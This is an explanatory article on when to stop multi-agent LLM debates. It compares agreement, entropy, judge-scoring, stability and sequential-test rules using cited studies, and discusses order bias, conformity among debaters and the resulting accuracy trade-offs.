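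The later speeches affected Qwen3-4B more, moving 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way. Wrongly rejected solutions fell from 11.4% of the total to 7.5%, but wrongly accepted ones rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. Letting the proposer reply therefore left this judge about as accurate as before, but it wrongly accepted more solutions and wrongly rejected fewer. That shift may matter a good deal to someone who uses the verdicts as rewards, since accepting a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it.

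The order of speaking creates the same problem within a round. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) explains that when debaters speak in turn, the second has an extra opportunity to attack and gets the last word, which the first cannot rebut. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) raises the same concern. Judges may also add their own bias, as *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to favour whichever side concluded the debate.

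A stopping check can make the verdict depend on speaking order rather than on which side is right. Suppose a judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence. Each debater has one argument that multiplies the odds for its side by 9 until the opponent answers it. If the judge checks after every speech, the first speaker reaches 90% immediately and wins. If the judge waits until both have spoken, the second speaker cancels the first argument, adds its own and wins, also at 90%. If both write simultaneously, the two arguments offset each other, the judge stays at 50%, and the debate continues.

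Many experiments, including those of Elasky and colleagues, use simultaneous turns to remove the advantage of speaking second. But after the opening round neither side has answered the other, so a verdict at that point rests on two untested cases. Swapping which debater speaks first doesn't fully solve the problem either. *When Order Matters* (2026), which reports a first-speaker bias in debates among peers, points out that changing the order changes the debate itself, because each reply depends on what came before. Running the debate in both orders can reveal the bias, but it takes twice the compute.

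### Human judges who paid for each round

The human judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues chose when to stop, and their logarithmic score fell by 0.05 for each extra round. They received an hourly wage regardless of their score, but competed for a place on a leaderboard. With human debaters, they reached 84% accuracy in an average of 2.7 rounds. In consultancy, where a single expert defended an answer that was wrong half the time, they reached 74% in an average of 4.0 rounds.

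The penalty for each extra round was small compared with the points a judge could gain from greater certainty, so the scoring rule gave judges no strong reason to rush. For a calibrated judge who is 95% sure, becoming completely certain would raise the expected score by 0.29 points, nearly six times the penalty for one round. That possible gain falls below the penalty for one round only when the judge is more than about 99.4% sure. A judge may sensibly stop well before then, because one more round seldom settles a question completely.

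Some judges still stopped too hastily, which led to a third of the wrong verdicts. About six of these hasty stops came after a single round, and two came right after the judge changed their mind. The debaters gave their opening statements simultaneously, so a judge who stopped after one round had not seen either debater answer the other. Michael and colleagues looked for hasty stops only among the wrong verdicts, so their count does not show whether one-round verdicts were less accurate than those reached after more rounds.

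These judges could learn more from later rounds than judges in the coding debates could. They could not read the story, and each round revealed at most about 1.8% of it in quotations, while a judge of code sees the whole solution from the start. But *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which also hid the text from its judges, found that additional rounds improved consultancy but not debate. Its model judges were also overconfident, whereas people reading the same transcripts were underconfident, so a confidence threshold that suits a human judge would probably end the debate too soon with a model judge.

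People and models can also respond differently to a debate as a whole. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for a verdict before and after debates with three turns a side. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, on topics where about half the judges began with a false belief. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The judges gave no verdict between turns, so the gains could have come from the openings or the replies.

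To avoid hasty verdicts, Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round after the first and after any change of mind by the judge. That would guarantee each side a reply at the two points when a judge is most likely to act on an unanswered argument. If the rule had corrected all of the roughly eight hasty mistakes without causing new ones, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%.

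## Stopping when the debaters agree

When debaters have no assigned sides, a stopping check can count their answers. If enough of them agree, the debate ends and their shared answer becomes the verdict. Counting requires no judge, labelled examples or knowledge of the subject. Whoever runs the debate still has to decide how much agreement to require, and how far to trust it once the debaters have read one another's answers.

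In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato applied five decision rules to the same debates. Groups of three, five or seven debaters took turns answering, in at most five sentences each, for up to five rounds. The debates used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions with four options), MMLU-Pro (harder ones with ten), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning) and CUAD (yes-or-no questions about clauses in contracts).

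Under the early-majority rule, a debate ends after any round in which more than half the debaters give the same answer. Under the unanimity rule, it ends early only if all of them give the same answer. If they never do, the majority answer wins. The stated-confidence rule never stops a debate early. Each debater rates its confidence from 1 to 5, and after five rounds the answer with the highest average rating wins. Of the remaining two rules, one uses an entropy threshold and the other uses a judge that scores the arguments.

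### An entropy threshold

A majority rule ignores how the minority divides. Stance entropy takes the whole spread of answers into account. If pᵢ is the share of debaters who give answer i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is zero when everyone agrees. Its maximum, H_max, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, for a group spread evenly over all of them. With n debaters, the debate ends once H falls below

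θ = H_max(1 − e^(−kn))

Bilgin and colleagues set k to 0.14 after trying different values on a separate set of 100 MMLU questions. At that value, the factor in brackets is 0.34 for three debaters and 0.62 for seven, so a larger group can stop with more dissent.

With four options, H_max is 2 bits. Three debaters who split 2–1 have an entropy of 0.92 bits, above their threshold of 0.69, so they continue until they are unanimous. Seven debaters who split 3–2–2 have an entropy of 1.56 bits, above their threshold of 1.25, and also continue. If the seven split 4–3, the entropy is 0.99 bits and the debate stops. If they split 4–2–1, the leading answer is ahead by two votes rather than one, but the entropy is 1.38 bits and the debate continues, because entropy depends more on how many different answers remain than on the size of the lead.

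The number of options matters too, because it raises the threshold without changing the entropy of a given split.

| Options | Threshold, three debaters | 2–1 split | Threshold, seven debaters | 4–3 split | 3–2–2 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | continue | 0.62 | continue | not possible |
| 4 | 0.69 | continue | 1.25 | stop | continue |
| 10 | 1.14 | stop | 2.08 | stop | stop |

With ten options, seven debaters stop on a 3–2–2 split, even though fewer than half of them support the winning answer. They would even stop on 2–2–2–1, which has an entropy of 1.95 bits and three answers tied for first. The same formula with the same k is therefore close to a unanimity rule on yes-or-no questions and looser than a majority rule on ten-option ones. This fits the published results for groups of three GPT-5-mini debaters, where the entropy rule has exactly the same accuracy and token count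 as unanimity on MMLU, and as early majority on MMLU-Pro.

Bilgin and colleagues expected their value of k to carry over to other numbers of options, and on MMLU-Pro accuracy changed little as k varied from 0.10 to 0.18. But to require the same level of agreement on every question, a user would have to reset k for each number of options. On open-ended questions, H_max has no obvious value.

### What the rules cost and gained

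The table gives accuracy for groups of five debaters running Qwen2.5-7B, with the average number of generated tokens per question in brackets.

| Rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 71.6% (287) | 51.4% (443) | 71.6% (219) | 72.8% (302) |
| Early majority | 76.2% (735) | 53.4% (1,646) | 70.2% (599) | 69.4% (831) |
| Unanimity | 77.4% (844) | 53.0% (2,045) | 69.8% (701) | 69.6% (989) |
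| Entropy threshold | 76.4% (717) | 54.0% (1,343) | 69.8% (697) | 69.4% (936) |
| Stated confidence | 74.6% (4,416) | 54.0% (5,667) | 71.4% (3,199) | 69.8% (4,757) |
| Judge's scores | 77.4% (1,043) | 55.2% (1,848) | 70.0% (1,106) | 69.4% (1,184) |

Debate helped on the multiple-choice questions but did slightly worse than a single model on the yes-or-no ones. GPT-5-mini also did worse with debate on contracts, scoring 83.4% alone and at most 81.8% in debate under any rule. Results on StrategyQA were more mixed, because Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, rose from 59.2% alone to about 68% with three debaters.

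Within each task, the three vote-counting rules in the table differ by at most 1.2 points, less than most of these scores varied between runs. Token use is a better reason to choose between them. The stated-confidence rule ran every debate to round 5, which took three to six times as many tokens as early majority, with no consistent gain.

The entropy rule did best with seven debaters on ten-option questions. For the three small models and a mixture of them, it used 21–34% fewer tokens than early majority and scored 0.4 to 1.8 points higher. Most of the saving probably comes from splits such as 3–2–2, where a majority rule would require another round. With GPT-5-mini debaters, the two rules gave identical results, with no saving in tokens.

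None of this shows that the debate was necessary. Bilgin and colleagues did not compare their rules with a vote among independent answers. Even the round 1 answers were not independent, because the debaters answered in turn and the third saw the other two answers before giving its own.

### A judge that scores the arguments

The judge-based rule uses GPT-5-mini as a judge only if the debaters disagree after round 1. The judge gives each argument up to 5 points on each of eight criteria, for a maximum of 40. Each answer's score is the average of its supporters' scores. Suppose two debaters argue for A and score 24 and 28, while one argues for B and scores 33. A averages 26, so B leads despite having fewer votes.

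The debaters then revise their arguments and the judge scores them again. If the same answer leads in both rounds, the debate ends with that answer. If the lead changes or the scores tie, the rule uses the majority answer from the two rounds.

The largest gains came with Phi-4-mini on MMLU, where the judge-based rule scored 67–68%, five to seven points above the next-best stopping rule. However, GPT-5-mini alone answered 90.8% of these questions correctly, using an average of 550 tokens. Three Phi-4-mini debaters with GPT-5-mini as judge generated about 1,300 tokens and reached 67.2%. A judge that can already answer the question correctly can mark down a false argument even if the debate hasn't exposed the mistake. When GPT-5-mini both debated and judged, the judge-based rule did no better on MMLU than counting votes.

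The judge's strength probably explains much of this, but it can't explain all of it. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are also much weaker than GPT-5-mini on MMLU, yet the judge added at most one point to their debates. Phi-4-mini groups needed far more tokens to reach unanimity, which suggests they disagreed more often and so gave the judge more cases to decide. The judge also can't choose an answer that no debater has proposed. Having Phi-4-mini score its own debates would help separate the value of scoring arguments from the value of a better-informed judge, but GPT-5-mini was the only judge tested.

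### The case for stopping on agreement

Agreement rules work well when most questions are fairly easy and the debaters start from different positions. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide whether a passage supports the answer to a search query. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B start with assigned views, one that the passage is relevant and the other that it isn't. Each then criticises the other's case and gives a new label. If the labels match, the debate ends. If they still differ after round 2, a person decides.

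The two debaters start with opposing assigned views, so they can agree only if at least one changes its position. Their agreement should therefore be stronger evidence that an answer is right than agreement between debaters who happened to start with the same answer. On 700 test items, the labels they agreed on were 95.2% accurate, with relevant and irrelevant passages weighted equally, compared with 73.9% for a single call to the same model. Only 3.5% of items went to a person. A debate cost about seven times as much as a single call, but less than 0.05 cents.

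Stopping when the debaters agree doesn't require calibrating a probability or tuning a threshold. When Ban and colleagues used this rule to label 116,622 passages, about 90% of the debates ended after round 1 and another 7% after round 2. When they tried four debaters instead of two, unanimity became harder to reach, the share of items left for people rose to 11.2%, and accuracy fell slightly.

Agreement can also rise along with accuracy. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* on 50 graduate-level science questions, both rose over the first few rounds and levelled off at about round 4. These averages cannot show whether the groups that agreed were the ones that were right. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), stopping at consensus ended debates after less than two rounds on average, but by round 3 the debaters had reached a wrong consensus on nearly a quarter of the questions they initially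 disagreed on.

### What unanimity is evidence of

Debaters who have read one another's answers may come to agree without anyone finding a better argument. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers whether each of 600 programs was correct, and checked their verdicts by running the code. The models first answered independently. In three further rounds, each model saw the other six models' verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each verdict.

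On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange and to 99.3% after three. One model produced most of the unreadable responses, and without it, unanimity among the other six rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one exchange. The accuracy of the seven-model majority verdict hardly improved, rising from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs. When models changed their verdicts in the first exchange, 96.3% of the changes were to the majority verdict they had been shown.

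Shu repeated the first exchange with parts removed to find out what caused the convergence. The results below cover 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

| What each model received before its second verdict | Unanimous afterwards |
|---|---|
| An instruction to look again, with nothing from peers | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The peers' real verdicts, without their reasoning | 89.6% |
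| The peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Initially, 43.2% of the verdicts were unanimous. Simply asking the models to look again produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity seen in the full exchange. Showing models their peers' reasoning as well as their verdicts added only 4.3 points over showing the verdicts alone. When models changed their minds after seeing random verdicts, they moved towards the random majority about nine times in ten.

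The real majority was right on more than nine programs in ten, so many of the changes towards it must have corrected a lone model's mistake. But these changes also made the remaining errors harder to spot. Before the first exchange, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three exchanges, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and no model dissented on any of them.

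Among the 291 programs whose debates could be followed to the end, an early split was only a weak warning that the majority was wrong. The counts imply that the majority was right on about 91% of split votes and 93% of unanimous ones. Across all 600 programs, a split was a stronger warning, with the majority right on 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the rest. But 88 of the 98 programs with a 4–3 vote are missing from the 291 because some model later gave an unreadable response, so the debates that remained were mostly easy ones.

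Unanimity after the exchange was useful for a stopping rule because it was good evidence that more rounds would change little. It didn't help much in judging whether the verdict was right, since the debaters were unanimous on nearly every program by then. A simple majority vote before any exchange would have given almost the same accuracy and kept the record of who had disagreed.

### Longer debates and shared errors

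Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, followed debates among three copies of a small open model for twelve rounds. In a control condition, the copies revised their own answers the same number of times without seeing the others'. Among groups that initially disagreed, 94–99% of those that debated were unanimous by round 12, compared with about 36% of the controls.

Batra and colleagues converted this loss of independence into an effective number of voters:

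n_eff = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one debater being right and another being right. Three independent debaters count as three voters, and three that are always right or wrong together count as one. After twelve rounds, the debaters in initially divided groups counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, and the isolated ones as 1.70 to 2.10. A group that almost always agrees will score close to one, so the figure adds little to the unanimity rate. It still helps in interpreting a 3–0 vote after a long debate, which deserves about as much weight as one model's opinion.

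In the main experiment, with three rounds of exchange, debate beat a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points for two of the models and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the control. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups unanimously settled on its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% for the isolated copies.

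The two experiments differ on how much of the convergence comes from peers. In Shu's, a second look without peers produced most of it, while in Batra and colleagues', nearly two thirds of the divided groups stayed divided. The settings may explain the difference. Shu turned randomness off and explicitly told the models to take a careful second look, whereas Batra and colleagues sampled their debaters' answers at random, so copies of one model could keep giving different answers.

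They also differ on how much the arguments matter. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning shifted a Qwen debater's preference between two answers about twice as far as the peer's bare answer did. In Shu's experiment, reasoning added little, perhaps because most of the dissenters had already switched after seeing the bare verdicts. The debaters often seemed to have settled on an answer before writing any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues forced Qwen to answer right after it had read its peers' responses. In the cases where Qwen ended up changing its answer, this early answer matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% in the control.

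Debaters can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three models that all recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat but give contradictory explanations of how it works. On one set of medical questions, a round of debate made the reasoning of debaters who agreed slightly less similar, from 0.80 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical. Less similar reasoning doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong, but a stopping rule that checks only answers would miss even a direct contradiction between the explanations, which matters to a doctor who plans to rely on them.

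### Right answers that arrive late

Stopping on agreement can also end a debate before the debaters correct a wrong answer. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, object that consensus ends a debate even when the answer is wrong. They point to earlier work by Du and colleagues, in which debaters sometimes reached the right answer in a later round although none had started with it. In a fact-checking example from *MAD-Fact* (2025), three debaters playing a member of the public, a scientist and a news author agreed on a wrong answer in round 1. In round 2, the member of the public switched to the right one. A unanimity rule would have stopped the debate after round 1.

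Ban and colleagues continued 651 debates that had reached agreement in round 1. The agreed label was wrong in 5.0% of them after that round. Among the groups still in agreement, it was wrong in 3.9% after round 2 and 5.1% by round 5. One extra round might therefore have avoided a few premature verdicts, but continuing to round 5 would have lost that benefit. These were yes-or-no decisions that the debaters found fairly easy, so the result may not hold for harder questions.

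Stopping on a bare majority can lose much more accuracy. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared the first majority in each debate with the final answer. On MMLU exam questions, later rounds corrected a wrong majority in 13.2% of debates and overturned a correct one in 1.4%, so accepting the first majority would have lowered accuracy by about 12 points. On ethics questions, later rounds corrected only 3.3% and overturned 12.3%, so stopping there would have raised accuracy by 9 points. An operator would need labelled examples from the task to know which result to expect, which makes the rule less attractive, since part of its appeal is that it otherwise needs none.

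Cui and colleagues' remedy is to keep early answers as candidates instead of debating for longer. Their system scores every answer given during the debate. An answer's score rises when a debater adopts or keeps it and falls when a debater abandons it. Later rounds carry less weight because debaters conform more as they are exposed to their peers. The system also prompts debaters to change their answer only when they find a clear error in it.

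After one exchange, the full system averaged 64.4% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary debate settled by majority vote. The scoring alone raised accuracy to 61.4%, and the prompt alone raised it to 55.7%. All four versions stopped at the same point, so most of the gain came from adjudication.

Keeping early answers also guards against losing a right answer, because a vote taken only at the end cannot recover one that every debater has dropped by then. In *The Cost of Consensus*, the share of questions on which at least one Qwen debater had the right answer peaked at 66.3% in round 2 and fell to 64.5% in round 3.

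## Stopping when the verdicts no longer change

A stability rule ends a debate when little has changed since the previous round, whether or not the debaters agree. It is meant for debates that are stuck at a split such as five votes to two, where waiting for a unanimous verdict would only add rounds in which nobody changes their vote.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, built a statistical version of this check. Seven copies of one model act as both debaters and judges, assessing other models' work, for example by choosing the better of two answers. They first give independent verdicts, then debate as peers for up to ten rounds.

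### A test on the whole set of questions

After each round, the test counts how many of the seven judges are right on each question. It then fits a smooth model to the counts from all the questions, a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions:

S ~ w · BB(7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) · BB(7, α₂, β₂)

A Beta-Binomial describes coin tosses in which the bias varies from coin to coin. Each question has its own chance ψ that a judge gets it right, drawn from a Beta distribution, and the seven verdicts are seven tosses of that question's coin. A mixture of two Beta-Binomials can have one peak near 0 correct verdicts and another near 7. Expectation-maximisation, an iterative procedure, finds the mixture weight w and the four shape parameters.

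Let F_t(ψ) be the fitted share of questions on which a judge's chance of being right is at most ψ after round t. The test compares this curve with the previous round's and takes the largest vertical gap between them, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D_t = max over ψ of |F_t(ψ) − F_{t−1}(ψ)|

The debates end once D has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. One round isn't enough because D can rise again. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on JudgeAnything, a set of questions about images, D fell below 0.05 by round 3, rose, and stayed below 0.05 only from round 6.

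The example below has three judges and 100 questions, and uses the raw counts instead of fitted curves.

| Round | No judge right | One right | Two right | All three right | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | – |
| 2 | 26 | 10 | 10 | 54 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 57 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 29 | 6 | 6 | 59 | 0.02 |

At most two judges were right on 60 questions in round 1 and on 46 in round 2. This is the largest difference at any cut-off, so the gap between the two rounds is 0.14. The next two gaps are below 0.05, and the debates end after round 4. By then the accuracy of the majority verdict has risen from 60% to 65%.

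### Rounds saved and accuracy lost

Hu, Tan and colleagues tried 22 combinations of model and benchmark. The rule stopped the debate after four to seven rounds in 19 of them, after two rounds in another two, and after eight rounds in the remaining one. The average was 5.1 rounds, about half the ten-round cap. Accuracy was 0 to 1.03 points lower than after ten rounds, and 0.34 points lower on average.

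Each of these differences is smaller than the margin of error on the scores. But stopping early lowered accuracy in 18 combinations and raised it in none, which suggests that in the later rounds slightly more verdicts changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The averages don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction.

Ten rounds is also a generous baseline. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fixed three-round debate came within 0.03 to 0.61 points of the stability rule on all six benchmarks. Hu, Tan and colleagues say the adaptive version uses fewer rounds on average, but it ran for four to eight. A looser threshold would shorten the debates somewhat. On JudgeBench, which asks for the better of two responses, a threshold of 0.20 stopped the debate after four rounds instead of six.

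Ten rounds of debate did better than a majority vote among seven independent verdicts in 15 of the 22 combinations, tied in one and did worse in six. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| Model and benchmark | One judge | Majority vote, no debate | Stopped by the rule | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LLMBar | 76.7% | 77.8% | 81.3% (5 rounds) | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, JudgeBench | 63.7% | 66.1% | 67.7% (6 rounds) | 68.1% |
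| Qwen-2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 59.8% | 62.4% | 58.0% (5 rounds) | 58.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, BIG-Bench | 74.4% | 76.6% | 72.0% (7 rounds) | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BIG-Bench | 78.7% | 81.8% | 73.7% (7 rounds) | 74.0% |

The BIG-Bench questions ask whether a statement about sport is plausible. Llama judges that debated these questions did worse than a single Llama judge, and the stability rule ended their debates only after nearly all of the loss had occurred. The rule compares each round only with the previous one, so it can't detect that the first verdicts were the best. Hu, Tan and colleagues explain that on simple tasks the judges mostly agree from the start, so debate adds little. That would account for a gain near zero, but not for a loss of 7.8 points.

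### What the rule decides

The test counts correct verdicts, so it can run only on questions with known answers. It also sets one debate length for a whole dataset. The published algorithm collects the counts for all the questions after each round and returns a single round number along with the fitted parameters. A separate procedure in the same paper applies the unanimity rule to individual questions. Hu, Tan and colleagues do not explain how the two procedures relate.

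An operator with a labelled sample can choose a length for future debates by plotting accuracy against the number of rounds, without using the stability test. For Llama on BIG-Bench, an operator using the plot would have chosen no debate, while one using the stability test would have chosen seven rounds.

A version without labels could count the votes for the most popular answer to each question, but it would measure agreement instead of accuracy. Another option is to track a judge's rating of how closely the debaters' positions align, as in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*.

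Even with labels, the distribution can stay the same while individual verdicts change. If all seven judges switch from right to wrong on ten questions in one round, and from wrong to right on ten others, the counts don't change and the gap is zero, although 20 verdicts have flipped. The threshold can also miss a steady decline. If the judges go from all right to all wrong on 4 questions in every 100 each round, the gap is 0.04 and the rule stops the debate, even though accuracy is still falling by 4 points a round. In the published results, accuracy moved by only about a point at most between the stop and round ten.

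Judges who are all wrong look just as stable as judges who are all right. On JudgeBench, the counts had moved towards 0 or 7 by round 2 with all four models. Gemma-3-4B's verdicts were wrong on 43% of the pairs when the rule stopped the debate, so many of those mistakes were probably unanimous.

### The proof that debate beats voting

Hu, Tan and colleagues also offer a proof that the final verdict after debate is more likely to be right than the first majority vote. In their model, each judge interprets a question through a hidden "concept", roughly a way of framing it, and one concept is true. After each round, the judges use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about which concept applies.

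| Assumption | Where it is doubtful |
|---|---|
| The true concept gives the best chance of a right verdict and also makes the question itself most probable | Ambiguous questions |
| No judge rules out any concept in advance | Seldom a problem |
| Given the concept, a judge's next response doesn't depend on the question or the transcript | Judges who copy a peer's answer without adopting its framing |
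| Given the concept, the judges respond independently | Copies of one model, and any judges who have read one another |
| At least one first response fits the true concept better than any other | Questions on which all seven start with the same mistake |

The independence assumption is the hardest to accept. Hu, Tan and colleagues concede that copying or shared biases would violate it, and a debate encourages copying. In the longer debates that Batra and colleagues studied, three debaters who initially disagreed ended up equivalent to barely more than one independent voter.

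Two steps in the proof are also weak. The first is a theorem that accuracy in the next round is higher if at least one response in the current round favours the true concept than if none does. This holds if the other responses are the same in both cases, but otherwise it can fail. Suppose two concepts are equally likely, and one response favours the true concept by 2 to 1 while the other six favour the false one by 2 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 1 to 32, so a judge who combines the evidence correctly gives the true concept a probability of 3%. If all seven responses had favoured neither concept, the probability would have stayed at 50%. The one correct response would outweigh the other six only if it favoured the true concept by more than 64 to 1. The second weak step uses the theorem to conclude that accuracy rises from every round to the next, although the theorem compares only two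 possible versions of the same round.

The second weak step in the proof is the assumption that a majority vote is about as accurate as the average judge, with a difference that becomes negligible in large groups. If seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, and the advantage grows with more judges. Choi and colleagues prove that if the judges are independent, a large enough vote is almost certain to be right, even if the correct answer is only slightly more popular than the next. So even if debate improves the average judge, the proof with the weak step doesn't show that debate beats a majority vote.

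### Plateaus in a single debate

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, apply a stability rule to one question at a time, without needing to know the correct answer. Two debaters from different model families diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms, each giving probabilities for several diseases in every round. A moderator combines the probabilities, weighting the debater with the better arguments more heavily. It tracks how much uncertainty the round removed from the combined forecast, and how far apart the two debaters are on a scale from 0 to 1. The debate is supposed to end when both measures have levelled off for two rounds, provided the cited evidence is good enough. The default thresholds are 0.02 for the first measure and 0.05 for the second.

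On 1,500 cases, the system named the right disease 77.8% of the time in an average of 2.7 rounds. A debate with a fixed level of hostility, using Liang and colleagues' method, scored 74.1% in 3.3 rounds and used 23% more tokens. But the system also prompted its debaters to become less combative as the debate went on, and filtered out weak evidence. When Chang and Chang switched off each of these features in turn, accuracy fell by 3.9 to 6.0 points. They never switched off the stopping rule, so its contribution is unknown.

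Their worked examples don't show a plateau either. In a case of dengue fever, GPT-4o named dengue in round 1, while Gemini 1.5 Pro said only "viral infection". Disagreement then fell from 0.56 to 0.37 to 0.02, and the debate stopped after the largest drop. Stopping was reasonable because the debaters agreed by then, but a two-round plateau would have required more debate. In a case of hepatitis, only the final round was flat. The average of 2.7 rounds is also hard to reconcile with the rule, because two flat rounds in a row require at least three rounds of debate unless the moderator also counts predictions made before the debate.

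*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested a simpler plateau rule on a writer agent and a critic agent that revise an answer together instead of debating it. The rule turns each draft into a vector that represents its meaning, and stops when two drafts in a row each barely differ from the previous one. On 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages, it stopped after an average of 3.9 rounds instead of six and used 38% fewer tokens. The quality score fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

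However, a fixed limit of three rounds saved 53% with no loss, and keeping the first draft saved 86% and scored 0.030 higher than running all six rounds. So although the plateau rule stopped when the drafts no longer changed, that was usually not the best place to stop. A version that also had a model score every draft, and stopped when the score no longer rose, used more than twice as many tokens as the full six rounds.

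Shrivastava also calculated how much a perfect chooser would gain by picking the highest-scoring draft for each question. The gain was 0.115 over the six-round baseline, which Shrivastava takes as evidence that much better drafts exist but can't be identified with any available signal. Some of that gain is probably not real, because the scores came from a small model and were noisy. The highest of several noisy scores will be above their average even when all the drafts are equally good.

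### When one model keeps giving the same answer

Researchers have tried the same idea on the reasoning of a single model. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. To save tokens, a program can ask for the current answer at regular intervals and stop the model when several answers in a row match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested this in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, using a small DeepSeek model that attempted each of 500 mathematics problems three times. They looked for the first point at which three successive answers agreed and contained no hedging word such as "wait" or "but". The answer at that point was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the model finished its reasoning.

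On one problem, the model gave 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. Many early answers seem to be placeholders, given only because the model has to answer. In the first tenth of the reasoning, two differently worded requests for an answer at the same point produced different answers 54% of the time. Mo and colleagues also examined 134 wrong stops by hand and found that the model had really settled on the wrong answer in only a quarter of them.

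Requiring more matching answers in a row made stopping more reliable but removed most of the token saving. A rule that required twelve in a row saved 32% of the tokens, and about one stop in nine gave an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Of these 216 stops, 155 were premature verdicts, because the model would have gone on to correct itself. Only 16 kept a right answer that the model would have changed to a wrong one. Requiring thirty in a row saved only 8% of the tokens, and 7% of stops still gave an answer that the model would have abandoned.

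Mo and colleagues then tested 3,520 variations of the rule against three standards they had fixed in advance. To meet the strictest, a variation had to save at least 10% of the tokens and lose no more than one point of accuracy. To meet the loosest, it had to save at least 30% and lose no more than 3.5 points. No variation met any of the three. DEER, a rule that stops when the model gives a high probability to a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, met all of them. At its most cautious setting, it saved 28% of the tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy.

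The 40-point loss probably won't carry over to debate, because a debater normally finishes its reasoning before answering in each round, whereas these programs forced answers from unfinished reasoning. The balance of 155 to 16 may not carry over either. The model was usually right if left to finish, while later rounds of a debate often make about as many verdicts wrong as they correct. All the problems also came from competition mathematics.

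The warning about repeated evidence applies to debates because a judge who reads the partial transcript after every round rereads everything it saw before. If it gives the same verdict three times, those verdicts deserve much less weight than three independent ones. Repeated answers from debaters who have read one another's answers also deserve much less weight than independent answers, no matter how many rounds without a change the stopping rule requires.

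DEER's success suggests checking how confident a model is in its answer, as well as whether the answer has changed. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* has a leader model answer alone first, and stops there if the leader gave every token of its answer a high enough probability. Otherwise one peer challenges the answer, and if the leader is still unsure after revising it, another peer offers support. The method works on one question at a time without labels, and uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model. It relies on the leader being less confident when it is wrong, so it would accept a wrong answer if a peer had made the leader confident in it.

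## A sequential statistical test on the judge's scores

A stability rule can't distinguish debaters who have settled on a right answer from those who have settled on a wrong one. But an operator with a record of past debates can check whether the judge's scores in a new debate look more like those from debates that ended well or badly. Andrea Morandi proposed a sequential test of this kind in *Sequential Consensus Building for Multi-Agent Debates* (2025), a short technical disclosure, then developed and tested it in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, published in May 2026.

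### Wald's test

The test dates from the Second World War. The US Navy compared projectile designs by firing them in pairs, with the number of firings fixed in advance. A captain objected that an experienced officer would often see which design was better long before the last firing. As QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts, Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis couldn't fully solve the problem of when to stop and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald published his solution, now called the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* in June 1945.

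In Morandi's version, the judge reads the debaters' latest positions after each round and gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how far they agree. The test weighs two hypotheses. Under H₁ the debaters have usefully converged, and under H₀ they have not. Let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the probability densities of a score s under each. After r rounds the test adds up the logarithms of their ratios:

Λ_r = ln[f₁(s₁)/f₀(s₁)] + … + ln[f₁(s_r)/f₀(s_r)]

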